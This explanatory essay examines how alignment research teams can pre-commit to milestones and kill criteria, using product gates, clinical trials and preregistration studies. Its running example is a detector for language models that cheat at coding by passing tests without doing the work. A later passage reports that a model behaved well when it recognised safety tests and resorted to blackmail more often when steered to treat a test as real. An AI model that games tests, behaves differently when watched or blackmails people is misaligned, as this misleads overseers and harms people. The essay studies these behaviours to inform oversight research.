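# Pre-committed milestones and kill criteria for alignment research agendas

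## What milestones and kill criteria are

In research planning, a milestone is a result that a team names in advance as evidence that its work is succeeding. A kill criterion is a condition paired with a date, and if the condition holds on that date, the team stops the work or cuts it back. Product managers, drug regulators and defence research funders have used similar tools for decades. They are newer in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and few alignment research groups have published a complete kill criterion.

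Suppose six researchers spend a year on a method for detecting when a language model cheats at programming, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. By December the method catches two kinds of cheating, misses three others and costs more to run than anyone hoped. Half the team thinks it is a promising start, and the rest think it is a dead end. Nobody wrote down in January what would count as failure, so the team has no agreed way to settle the argument, and the work continues.

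### The vocabulary

An alignment research agenda is a sustained line of work, larger than one project, built on a claim about how to make AI systems do what people intend. The six researchers' agenda might rest on the claim that signs of cheating are visible inside a model even when its output looks clean. An agenda also has a theory of change, which is the series of steps by which the research should reduce risk from AI. In this example, the signs have to exist, a tool has to read them, the tool has to keep working on models and tasks its makers never tried, and a developer has to run it and act on its alarms. A milestone tests one of these steps. The agenda can continue after a missed milestone unless the team also wrote down that missing it would be fatal. That written condition is a kill criterion.

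A time box is a looser commitment in which a team fixes a period for free exploration in advance and must decide at the end whether to continue. Because a time box doesn't specify what results would justify continuing or stopping, a team can adopt one before it knows what to measure.

Any rule for stopping can go wrong in two ways. A false stop means dropping an agenda that would have succeeded, and a false continuation means keeping one that would fail. A stricter rule produces fewer false continuations but more false stops, and reducing both requires better evidence.

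Suppose now that the six work in mechanistic interpretability, which is research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. These numbers, the model's internal activity, are hard to interpret because a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this activity as a set of features. It is trained to rebuild the original numbers from those features while using only a few of the many available at a time, and these two goals compete. Researchers hope that each feature then matches a concept people can understand, such as flattery or a Python error message, without anyone having told the network which concepts to look for.

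A linear probe is much cruder. The researcher collects labelled examples of honest code and cheating code, then fits a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that is high for one and low for the other. This gives a simple classifier for one property. A probe needs labels and explains very little, but it takes little compute and often works well. It is therefore a natural baseline, meaning the simplest existing method for the same task, which a new method must match or beat. Another baseline for the cheating detector would be to prompt a second language model to classify the code. Researchers can use such comparisons to decide what to work on, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when it cut back its research on sparse autoencoders in 2025.

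### The seven parts of a complete criterion

Had the team written a full kill criterion in January, it might have read like this:

> We claim that a detector built on sparse-autoencoder features generalises to unfamiliar kinds of cheating better than a linear probe does. By 30 June, our detector should catch at least 10 percentage points more cheating than a probe trained on the same labelled examples. The test will use five kinds of cheating that were not in the training data for either detector, with both set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of honest code. A researcher from another group will run the test. If our detector falls short, four of us will move to other projects within a month and two will stay to write up the results.

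It has seven parts. Taking them out one at a time shows what each of them does.

| Part | In the example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Features carry over to unfamiliar cheating better than a probe does | The detector fails, and the team replies that detection was never the point |
| Measure | Share of cheating caught, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate | The team reports a high catch rate and leaves out the constant false alarms |
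| Baseline | A linear probe with the same training examples | The detector catches 85 per cent, which sounds fine until someone tries a probe and gets 88 |
| Threshold | 10 percentage points better | Supporters call a one-point gain a success and sceptics call it noise |
| Date | 30 June | The decisive result is always one more improvement away |
| Judge | A researcher from another group | The people whose jobs depend on the answer choose which test cases count |
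| Consequence | Four of the six move within a month | Everyone agrees that the detector missed, and the work goes on as before |

A criterion without a date or a consequence has no effect, and most people will eventually notice that. A missing claim or baseline is in one way worse, because the team can run the test on time, pass it, and draw the wrong conclusion without realizing it.

A milestone needs everything on the list except the consequence. For both milestones and kill criteria, the exact wording that determines whether the condition has been met is called the resolution criteria, a term from forecasting. The example's resolution criteria are still incomplete because they do not define cheating or specify whether the 10 points are an average over the five kinds or a minimum for each.

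Catching known kinds of cheating by today's models is a proxy task, meaning an objective task that researchers can do now and that stands in for the real goal. The team ultimately wants to catch cheating by later systems in forms nobody has labelled. A criterion can include all seven parts and still test a poor proxy.

### Experiments and agendas

Preregistration is a well-known way for scientists to commit in advance. Before seeing the data, a researcher files the hypotheses and planned analysis, usually with a public registry that records the date. Most of the evidence on whether advance commitment changes behaviour comes from this practice. But preregistration governs what the researcher may later claim about one experiment, not who keeps working on the subject or with what funding.

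An agenda-level commitment cannot simply be a preregistered experiment with a bigger penalty. Biotechnology companies keep plans for single experiments separate from plans for the whole programme. In *Frameworks for Decision-Making & Lessons Learned from "Failing Fast"*, Raleigh (2025), an investor at the venture firm Atlas Venture, advises teams to write down, before each experiment reads out, what full success would look like and which experiments would follow from it. Separately, before spending any money, a company should describe poor, middling and excellent versions of the drug it would need to end up with, and then compare the accumulating results with that description. In Raleigh's view, no single readout should close a programme. A company should consider closing one after a run of ambiguous experiments or a year of failed fundraising, or when the team has run out of ideas for the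 next step.

Raleigh also reports that one company, Nimbus Therapeutics, shut down 70 per cent of its programmes between 2016 and 2022, for scientific, commercial and competitive reasons. One of the surviving programmes produced a drug now held by the larger company Takeda, so an organisation can stop most of what it starts and still do well. The example is weaker evidence for kill criteria themselves, since Raleigh does not count how many of the programmes ended because they met a condition written down beforehand.

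An experiment's result can also point the opposite way from the right decision about the agenda. An experiment may fail because of mislabelled data, leaving the agenda as promising as before. Or every experiment may come out positive and the right decision may still be to stop, because the researchers could do more good elsewhere. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, gives a business example in First Round Review's *Grit or Quit*. Stewart Butterfield's company had an online game that was gaining customers and would probably have broken even within 31 months if its growth had held. He dropped it because the likely payoff was too small compared with what else the company might build, and went on to make the messaging service Slack. The seven-part criterion above doesn't include that kind of comparison. The six researchers can use it to judge whether their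 detector beats a probe, but they would still have to ask whether working on detectors is the best use of their time.

### Where the idea comes from

Research funders had a version of this in the 1970s. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, drew up eight questions for anyone proposing a programme, and the agency still uses them. The last, in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" Several others correspond to parts of a kill criterion. Explaining how people do the thing today, and where current practice falls short, gives the baseline. Explaining what is new in the approach, and why it should succeed, gives the claim. Another question covers how long the work will take. The rest cover the objective in plain language, who would care, the risks and the cost. None covers the pass mark, who does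 the marking, or what happens to a programme that fails its mid-term exam, so a proposer can answer all eight well and still have no kill criterion.

The practice of attaching a consequence to a milestone came from product development. Robert Cooper devised the Stage-Gate process after studying how successful companies brought new products to market, and the name first appeared in print in 1988. The process divides a project into stages, with a gate before each one. *Stage-Gate®* (Cooper, 2026) explains that the team brings a set of results agreed beforehand to the gate, where senior managers use them to judge whether the project is ready for the next stage and whether it is still worth doing. They then choose Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle. A Go comes with a budget, a headcount, a timeline and the date of the next gate. The managers control these resources, so their decision takes effect directly.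 Spending rises from stage to stage as information improves, which Cooper compares to placing larger bets in stud poker as more cards are revealed.

Cooper contrasts this with the phase reviews NASA developed in the 1960s, which check whether a project is ready to proceed but not whether it is still worth doing. Many research check-ins work the same way. The team reports progress and everyone agrees on next steps, but nobody is responsible for asking whether the work should continue.

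Gates have a mixed record by their inventor's own account. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, cite survey data in which only 30 per cent of the projects that companies approve for development succeed in the market. They conclude that the rigour of gates has not produced consistently better decisions, but they give no figure for comparable companies without gates, so we can't tell from this figure whether gates helped. They also describe teams that came to treat getting through the gate as the goal. In the terms used here, they think the early American gates guarded mainly against false continuation, and that fast-moving industries have more to fear from false stops. Their remedy is a "Conditional Go", in which managers ask whether there is a good reason not to proceed. If there is none, the project moves ahead with tests built in to check the decision.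 This reverses the burden of proof, but it also invites what Cooper and Zhao call the perpetual-go machine, in which a project rolls from one short cycle to the next and nobody reconsiders it. To prevent this, they want managers to watch a few live metrics and call a review whenever those metrics worsen.

Clinical trials have the most exact kill criteria, because a stopping rule changes a trial's statistics. A trial may include interim analyses, which are planned looks at the data before the trial ends. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive trial designs, the FDA uses "stopping for futility" to mean ending a trial early on evidence that it is unlikely to show that the drug works. The FDA distinguishes binding futility rules, under which the trial must stop once it meets the condition, from nonbinding ones, which the people overseeing the trial may override after looking at all the interim results.

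Trials use both binding and nonbinding futility rules because the two affect the chance of a false success differently. Suppose a useless drug could still clear the final bar for effectiveness by luck. Under a nonbinding rule, the designers have to count every such case as a false success, because the trial might continue even after meeting the futility condition at the interim look. Under a binding rule, they count only the cases in which the trial did not meet that condition, so the chance of a false success is the same or lower. Any reduction lets them lower the final bar a little. If the sponsor then continues past a binding stop, the lower bar is no longer justified, and the FDA will probably treat the trial as having failed to show that the drug works, whatever the final data.

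The more recent advice favours flexibility. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international council of regulators and drug companies, recommends specifying and justifying futility rules in advance but generally making them nonbinding. The decision to stop may have to take account of safety data and other results that no formula anticipated. An alignment team has no approval threshold to protect, so the statistical argument for binding rules mostly doesn't apply, but the practice of saying beforehand whether a rule is binding carries over. Regulators also want interim comparisons kept to people who are independent of those running the trial, which is a model for choosing who judges a research agenda. The 2019 guidance says not to bring the next interim analysis forward just because the current result is close to the stopping boundary, a temptation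 that research teams with movable deadlines will also face.

Many readers know the term "kill criteria" from Duke, who offers the shortest formula, which she calls "states and dates": "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), Wharton's short guide based on her book *Quit*, presents the same idea as a list of "unlesses" attached to a goal, such as developing a product unless it misses certain benchmarks within two months. The formula includes a measure, a threshold, a date and a consequence, but leaves out the claim and the baseline. Duke covers the judge separately, advising founders to review their criteria regularly with an outside adviser who has not sunk years into the company. She also allows some criteria to end the work automatically and others only to require people to find out more before deciding.

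Duke also advises testing the hardest part first, an idea she takes from Astro Teller of Google's X laboratory. Someone who wants a monkey to juggle torches on a pedestal should start by training the monkey, because anyone can build a pedestal, and having built one only makes it harder to quit. She also recommends looking for leading indicators. If a new salesperson needs six months to close a deal, the founder can write down how many more early enquiries there should be after one month. For the six researchers, the hard part is catching unfamiliar cheating, and building a detector that does well on the kinds it trained on is the easy part. They would learn more from testing a detector on a single unfamiliar kind in March, three months before the deadline, than from polishing a tool for the cheating they already know how to catch.

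## Does committing in advance make evaluation more honest?

The argument for writing a criterion in January is that the six researchers are likely to judge their detector less impartially in June. By then they will have spent half a year on it, and people tend to be lenient when judging work they have invested in. They will also have seen the results, so they can pick whichever measure makes the detector look best. A criterion written beforehand prevents both, because anyone can compare the results with it.

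One problem with choosing measures after seeing the results is that each extra comparison adds another chance of a lucky success. Suppose the detector is no better than a linear probe, and the team can compare the two on five kinds of cheating at two false-alarm rates, for ten comparisons in all. If each has a 5 per cent chance of favouring the detector by luck, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real comparisons would overlap, which lowers the figure, but a real team would also have more than ten to choose from. The team can report a lucky result without lying if each researcher believes that the comparison that worked was the one that mattered all along.

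Choosing the measure in advance solves the arithmetic problem for any team that sticks to it. It takes experiments to find out whether people are lenient towards their own projects and whether a written standard changes what they do.

### Do people judge their own projects leniently?

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action after choosing it. In the classic experiment, reported in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a financial executive at a company with falling earnings. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for development, and the other half read that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it. Students whose own choice had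 turned out badly gave the division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave between $8 million and $9.5 million.

The result has not held up reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the same scenario in Polish with 365 people, about one and a half times as many as Staw had. Participants gave more money to products that were doing well, and whether they had made the first decision themselves made no detectable difference. Unlike Staw's students, however, the Polish participants did not write a short justification of their first choice. If people escalate because they want to justify themselves, that step could matter a good deal, especially for researchers, who justify their agendas in every grant application.

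An earlier test by Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) gave 365 subjects advertising and product-design decisions and also found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons. More recently, the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw's findings on personal responsibility.

The broader literature on sunk costs, meaning money or effort that nobody can get back, is more favourable. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 effect sizes from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence that past spending sways later choices. The size of the effect differed between decisions about using something already paid for, such as going to a play because you have a ticket, and decisions about putting more money into an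 unfinished project. Familiarity with economic reasoning did not reliably protect people. But the individual studies disagree, and in one computer game about digging for treasure, most players ignored what they had already spent on reaching an island. If researchers published null results less often than positive ones, the pooled estimate will be too high.

Alignment researchers mostly invest effort rather than their own money, and the evidence for a sunk-cost effect is weaker for effort. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026, *Cognition*) describe an unsettled debate about whether mental effort produces the effect at all. One apparent demonstration failed a series of direct replications.

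A widely cited 1987 study suggested that people responsible for a failure look for information selectively. Schultze and colleagues (2012) repeated that study with a much larger sample, then ran two more experiments with improved methods. They found that people responsible for a failure searched for information in the same way as everyone else. If these people are lenient, it is probably in how they weigh what they have found. The six researchers would probably have run the probe comparison without promising to, so the useful part of their criterion would be the rule for interpreting the result.

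The first step of the argument has support, but less than its popularity suggests. Product on Purpose's *Kill criteria / Tripwires*, an entry in an online catalogue of decision methods, describes escalation as one of the most replicated findings in decision research, but the replications of Staw's experiment don't support that claim. A team would be wise to guard against favouring its own agenda, without assuming the bias is always present or always large.

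### Do targets set beforehand help?

Even if the bias is real, a written target might not correct it. Two directly relevant experiments support somewhat different conclusions.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to respond to bad news about a losing project. One of the three that worked best was to set minimum targets and agree that missing them would lead to a change of policy, which is very nearly a kill criterion. Another was to make a negative outcome less threatening to the decision maker. The third was to judge decision makers on how they reached a decision rather than on how it turned out.

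Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to repeat the work in 2021 and found no support for the third technique. They followed the original procedure closely and found no effect of holding people accountable for process or for outcome, even after they tried a stronger manipulation. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications, marks this attempt as failed and lists no others. The attempt didn't test minimum targets, so the finding that matters most for kill criteria has no replication on that record, successful or failed. The failure to replicate another result from the same experiment is still a reason to trust that finding a little less.

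In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives who had to decide whether to abandon a failing product launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards carrying on. Neither better information nor committing at launch to a stopping rule of their own did much to reduce it. Committing to a rule already determined for them worked better, as did bringing in a new decision maker when the time came to stop or continue. The new decision maker did marginally better than the rule, but no aid removed the bias completely.

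This is awkward for the usual advice, including Duke's, that people write their own criteria. Simonson and Staw's result seems to favour self-set targets, since the decision makers in that experiment set their own, according to Product on Purpose. A few explanations could reconcile the two findings. People who are optimistic at launch may write rules so generous that a failing project still passes. Or they may write sensible rules and then feel entitled to revise them because they wrote them. Executives may also behave differently from business-school subjects. If either of the first two explanations is right, a research team could protect itself by having someone outside the team set the threshold, or at least agree to it and keep the only editable copy.

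Boulding and colleagues' result also suggests that advance commitment may not be necessary. If a fresh decision maker does as well as a predetermined rule, an organisation could skip the January document and ask an outsider in June. But the evidence for fresh decision makers is not solid. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which lists replications of Staw's experiment, gives a mixed outcome for a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. An outsider would also have to learn the field quickly, probably from the people whose work is under review. A written criterion gives that outsider something to check the team's account against, so it makes sense to use both.

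A fixed threshold may also keep a standard steady from one project to the next. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that wrongly continuing an earlier project and wrongly stopping one had different effects on how far managers escalated their commitment to the next product. A lab that has just abandoned an approach that a rival then made work may judge its next agenda differently than it would have a year earlier. If the lab writes down a threshold in advance, its last mistake can still affect where it sets the threshold, but not how it applies it later.

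None of this tests kill criteria as people actually use them. The Product on Purpose entry reports that a search for controlled comparisons between teams with and without kill criteria found none.

### What registration did to published results

Most of the evidence about choosing measures after seeing the results comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers now often register their plans in advance.

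*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of success, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and from then on the investigators had to declare their primary outcome before they had results.

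The interpretation is more convincing because 12 of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without a declared primary outcome, the investigators could have presented some of these trials as successes.

Still, this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Standard care for heart disease improved, which left less room for new treatments to improve on it. Earlier researchers may have already found the easy treatments. Reporting standards became stricter. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out two rival explanations, because the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and industry sponsorship was unrelated to whether a trial succeeded. But registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so nobody can separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed around then.

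For a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan before the researchers collect any data and commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing papers from the same period. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

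Part of this gap reflects what researchers chose to study. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may replicate a finding because they doubt it. But among the registered reports on original questions, the success rate was still only about 50 per cent. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier hypotheses because a null result won't prevent publication. Even so, honest testing could not plausibly produce a 96 per cent success rate, because even good studies miss some real effects. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, only about 80 per cent of the papers would report success.

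What the comparison can't show is that the written plan caused the difference. A registered report also removes the journal's preference for positive results, and with it much of the author's motive for finding them. This resembles Simonson and Staw's technique of making bad news less threatening. An alignment organisation that copied the plan but not the protection would be copying half of the arrangement. The six researchers could commit themselves to a threshold in January, and if four of them expected to lose their jobs by missing it, they would have every reason to look for a generous reading in June. Their example criterion moves them to other projects instead, which lowers the stakes. (Threats of termination may also make people less inventive, a separate worry for exploratory work.)

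### What a registered plan leaves unfixed

Some critics think preregistration is overrated. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that the deeper problem in psychology is weak theory. A statistical test is evidence about a theory only if the theory implies the prediction being tested. When the link between them is loose, the result is weak evidence for or against the theory, and registering the prediction in advance doesn't change that. When the link is tight, readers can see for themselves that the prediction follows from the theory, so registration adds little.

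The objection has some force for the cheating detector. The team's claim about unfamiliar cheating doesn't imply 10 percentage points rather than 4, or success by June rather than the following March. The team chose the number based on what it thought would justify another year of work. If the detector falls short, a defender can honestly say that the result doesn't contradict the claim.

I think the reply has to separate using a criterion to test a scientific claim from using it to allocate people's time. The test is only as good as the theory behind it, but the allocation rule, which is what matters for funding, can work even when the theory is vague, just as a bank can refuse a loan without a theory of why the business will fail. *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (Nosek et al., 2019), to which Szollosi and colleagues were replying, also presents planning as a skill that improves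 with practice. On that view, trying to write down what a theory predicts is useful even if the team discovers that it predicts nothing in particular. A team that discovers this early can work on the theory instead of the detector.

A more practical objection is that researchers often don't follow their plans. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) examined every article that had earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Of the 27 preregistered studies in these articles, only two had no deviations from the plan. The researchers disclosed every deviation in one of the other 25 studies and none at all in nine. The deviations mostly concerned sample size, the rules for excluding participants, and the statistical analysis.

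Even advocates of open science can fail to follow the practices they recommend. Protzko and colleagues argued in a paper that rigorous practices, including preregistration, make findings easier to replicate. Writers at the psychology magazine Spiegeloog (2024) found a plan for analysing the replications in the paper's public files, but could find no preregistration for its causal claims. The journal retracted the paper later that year.

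Deviating from a plan is not always wrong. A researcher who discovers that a tenth of the labels are wrong should correct them, whatever the plan says. Deviations become a problem when readers see the badge and assume that the authors followed the plan. But these examples also count in favour of written plans, since Claesen and colleagues could find the deviations only by comparing the articles with the plans. Hardly anyone made that comparison until a research team took it on as a project. For the cheating detector, this suggests that the team should keep a dated list of changes to its criterion, and that somebody should have the job of reading the original text on 30 June.

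### From single studies to whole agendas

All of this evidence concerns single decisions, trials or hypotheses. The typical participant in the Polish replication finished the survey in about twelve minutes and had no colleagues, reputation or career in consumer products. An alignment agenda can run for years, and its researchers become attached to it in ways that no role-play reproduces, which might make the bias worse. They also learn far more about it than a participant can from a page of figures, which gives them better reasons to persist when an outsider would stop.

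The nearest evidence on long programmes comes from industry, and it isn't encouraging. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) reviewed how the former handset maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources among its innovation projects. The company used stage gates of the kind Cooper designed, which ought to limit early commitment, but projects escalated anyway. Early in development, uncertainty was so high that nobody could disprove a project's business case. Later, when better information was available, people were focused on finishing and less inclined to update the case. When somebody did revise a business case downwards, the extra organisational attention seemed to make cancellation less likely.

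This is a review of one company, in a business very unlike research. But an alignment agenda's theory of change is something like a business case, and it is easy to imagine the same sequence. In the first year it is too early to say whether features carry over to unfamiliar cheating. By the third year there is enough data to tell, but the team is busy preparing the tool for release. Then a bad result draws the interest of senior people, who assign two more engineers to fix it. The seven-part criterion protects against some of this, because its date falls before the work has gathered much momentum and its consequence takes effect without a fresh debate. It doesn't help with the early period, when no result could count against the agenda.

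Two lessons from medicine and psychology also apply to alignment research. Choosing among many measures makes a good result by chance more likely in any field, and machine learning offers an unusually large choice of models, datasets and metrics. It is also useful in any field to keep the original text for comparison. The size of the effects, however, does not carry over. In a heart trial, doctors broadly agree on what a heart attack is and why preventing one matters, whereas the detector team's five kinds of cheating are only a proxy. A trial also tests the same drug throughout, while the model the detector team studies in January may be out of date by June. A criterion for an agenda will therefore need amending more often than a trial protocol, and each amendment is another chance to make it more lenient.

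*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is the fullest proposal for bringing these practices into alignment research. It sets out eight principles, including preregistration, reporting of null results and independent verification. How much of the code applies depends on what a claim is used for. Exploratory work needs no preregistration, and researchers only have to label conjectures as conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest, and keep a register of what they are unsure about. Empirical claims used to steer an agenda need a preregistration or an analysis plan, full reporting of null results, and enough material for others to repeat the work. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk have stricter requirements, including adversarial testing or independent replication, and claims that justify deploying a system have the strictest.

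Navaie supports the need for such a code with a pilot survey of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent check of its central claim, and only one met the standard for complete reporting, although nine discussed their limitations in some substance. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also scored all ten papers alone. A separate audit applied the code's scoring scheme to eight influential papers. A second coder scored three of them and agreed with the first on 83 per cent of the scores. Every group of papers scored zero for full reporting. Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every group too, but the published averages for three of the four groups are 0.75 or 1 out of 2, and a paper can score 1 for strong internal checks with no outside ones.

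This shows that coders can apply the scheme, but not that following the code makes research better. Navaie acknowledges this and calls for a trial in which a lab or funder adopts the code and a comparison group does not. Navaie also says the requirements could slow research or discourage exploration.

The rule for claims that steer agendas is the part closest to a kill criterion, but it leaves two gaps. Navaie would have outsiders verify a share of claims, chosen by lottery so that no lab could pick its safest result, but only for the two highest tiers. Claims that steer agendas would face random audits of their released materials, while the researchers would still write their own analysis plans. That is uncomfortably close to the self-set rules that did so little for the executives Boulding and colleagues studied. The code, like preregistration, also leaves open what researchers do next.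 The six could register the probe comparison, miss their threshold, publish the null result with all their code, and comply in full while all six kept working on the detector.

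## Deciding whether an exploratory agenda is ready for kill criteria

The cheating detector is an easy case for a written criterion. By January the six researchers had a method, a rival method to compare it with, and labelled examples of cheating to test both on. A year earlier they might have had only a hunch that something changes inside a model when it cheats. They couldn't have set a threshold at that stage because they wouldn't have known what to measure. Navaie's code exempts such early work from preregistration, which seems right, but a team can keep calling its work exploratory indefinitely.

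### The argument for leaving exploration alone

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It urged other researchers to check their work against objective tasks connected to a safety goal. In a comment on the announcement, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind this advice. He thinks that asking for a theory of change, or for work that proves useful within ten years, steers people away from important science. In a version of the claim that he calls provocative, the most important breakthroughs are those whose theory of change nobody could have identified in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

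Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work can make AI safe should generally favour it. Ngo doubts that incremental work reliably makes AI safe. He wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he worries that the field will forget such research is possible. No milestone could settle this disagreement, because it is about which kind of success would matter.

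David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, answered the DeepMind team with a story about Galileo in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). In Bau's account, Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass in June 1609, built his own within days and soon raised its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. The Venetian senators doubled his salary because the instrument could show them distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Then he pointed it at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had worked on major questions in astronomy for years and looked up hoping to learn more about them. Bau agreed and revised the text. Galileo also had his answer within months of first looking, so his work is a poor example of a discovery that a deadline would have prevented.

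Neural networks are a better example. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) describes how the field moved towards support vector machines, a rival kind of classifier, because they did better on the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s. This was a reasonable response to the evidence. Suppose a lab had committed in 1998 to stop working on neural networks unless they beat support vector machines by 2003. Its criterion would have had a clear claim, a fair baseline and a firm date, but stopping would probably have been a serious mistake. Neural networks won later, once researchers had better training methods, far more data, and graphics processors designed for rendering images. The lab could not have promised any of these by a given date.

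Lotfi and colleagues add an argument specific to alignment, which is that people do not agree on what would make a system aligned or interpretable. In image recognition, researchers could agree on a test and compete on it, because whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is asking. If a field commits to measures before it has settled its definitions, it may make rapid progress towards whichever definition caught on first. For the six researchers, a threshold for catching cheating could also fix what they count as cheating, before they have looked at enough of it to know what should count.

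These are serious objections, but the historical examples all come from ideas that eventually succeeded. Nobody has a comparable list of ideas that researchers protected for twenty years and that still failed. Lotfi and colleagues concede that we can't observe the innovations benchmarks prevented, and they compare their position to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will matter. That is a good reason for a field to keep some unfashionable work going, but it gives a particular team much less guidance. Neural networks survived even though most researchers left and only a few stayed, so a team can stop work on an idea without ending it, as long as someone else continues.

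Ngo's examples also concern the practical consequences of a discovery, which are harder to foresee than its testable implications. Newton could not have predicted the industrial uses of mechanics, but he could calculate an orbit and compare it with the sky. Similarly, a researcher who cannot foresee an insight's uses can often name something that should happen if it is true. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against requiring a theory of change at the outset than against requiring a test at some point.

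### Research without a target

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic comes close to what Ngo and Bau recommend and has a good record. In Google DeepMind's account, the team picks an interesting question or odd behaviour and tries everything it can think of until it understands it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

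One project, led by Christina Lu under Lindsey's mentorship, began by asking what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays when it talks to users. The team explored for a month or two without a definite goal. Eventually they noticed that the first principal component of their data (the direction along which the data vary most) seemed to measure how Assistant-like the model was being, and they called it an assistant vector. They could set objective tasks only after this, such as finding out whether holding the vector at a high value makes a model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training) without making it less capable. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have made no progress if its members had tried to think of such tasks at the start.

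A second example shows another reason not to set a target. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become good at recognising safety tests and behaved impeccably during them. Lindsey's team altered its internal activity so that it treated the test as real use, to see what would happen. The model then resorted to blackmail more often, which suggested that its earlier good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. This result was informative because nobody had been aiming for it. There are many ways to make a model behave worse, so a team that had set out to raise the blackmail rate would have learned nothing by doing so. In such cases a team can set a target for the intermediate step, here suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, but not for the final measurement.

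The DeepMind team gives two reasons why Lindsey's group can do without a strict time limit. The group's members are among the first people to look inside each new Anthropic model, so they are likely to find something interesting. They also have unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Most researchers have neither advantage, and because DeepMind singled out this group for its success, we can't infer from its record how often the same approach fails elsewhere.

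### How long may a young theory wait?

Philosophers of science argued about a version of this problem in the 1970s. Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme over time instead of a single theory at a single moment. A programme is progressive if it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its defenders only adjust it to fit what others have already found. Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, which usually face contrary evidence from the start. One of his examples was the chemist William Prout's 1815 proposal that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit. The explanation, that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with different weights, came about a century later.

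Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard like this has no practical force without a time limit. A degenerating programme may always recover, so its defenders can always ask to wait longer, and Lakatos had given no reason to refuse them. Lakatos more or less accepted the point. He held that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if he admits how badly it is doing, but that journals and funders may reasonably refuse to publish or fund him.

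In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished two decisions that are often confused in this argument. To accept a theory is to treat it as the best available, and Laudan thought we should accept the one that has solved the most important problems so far. To pursue a theory is only to work on it, and he thought we should judge that by how fast the theory is currently solving problems. A scientist can therefore sensibly pursue a theory that she does not accept. For example, a new cheating detector that went from catching 20 per cent of cases to 60 per cent in three months may deserve more work, even though a linear probe still catches 88 per cent and is the one to use today.

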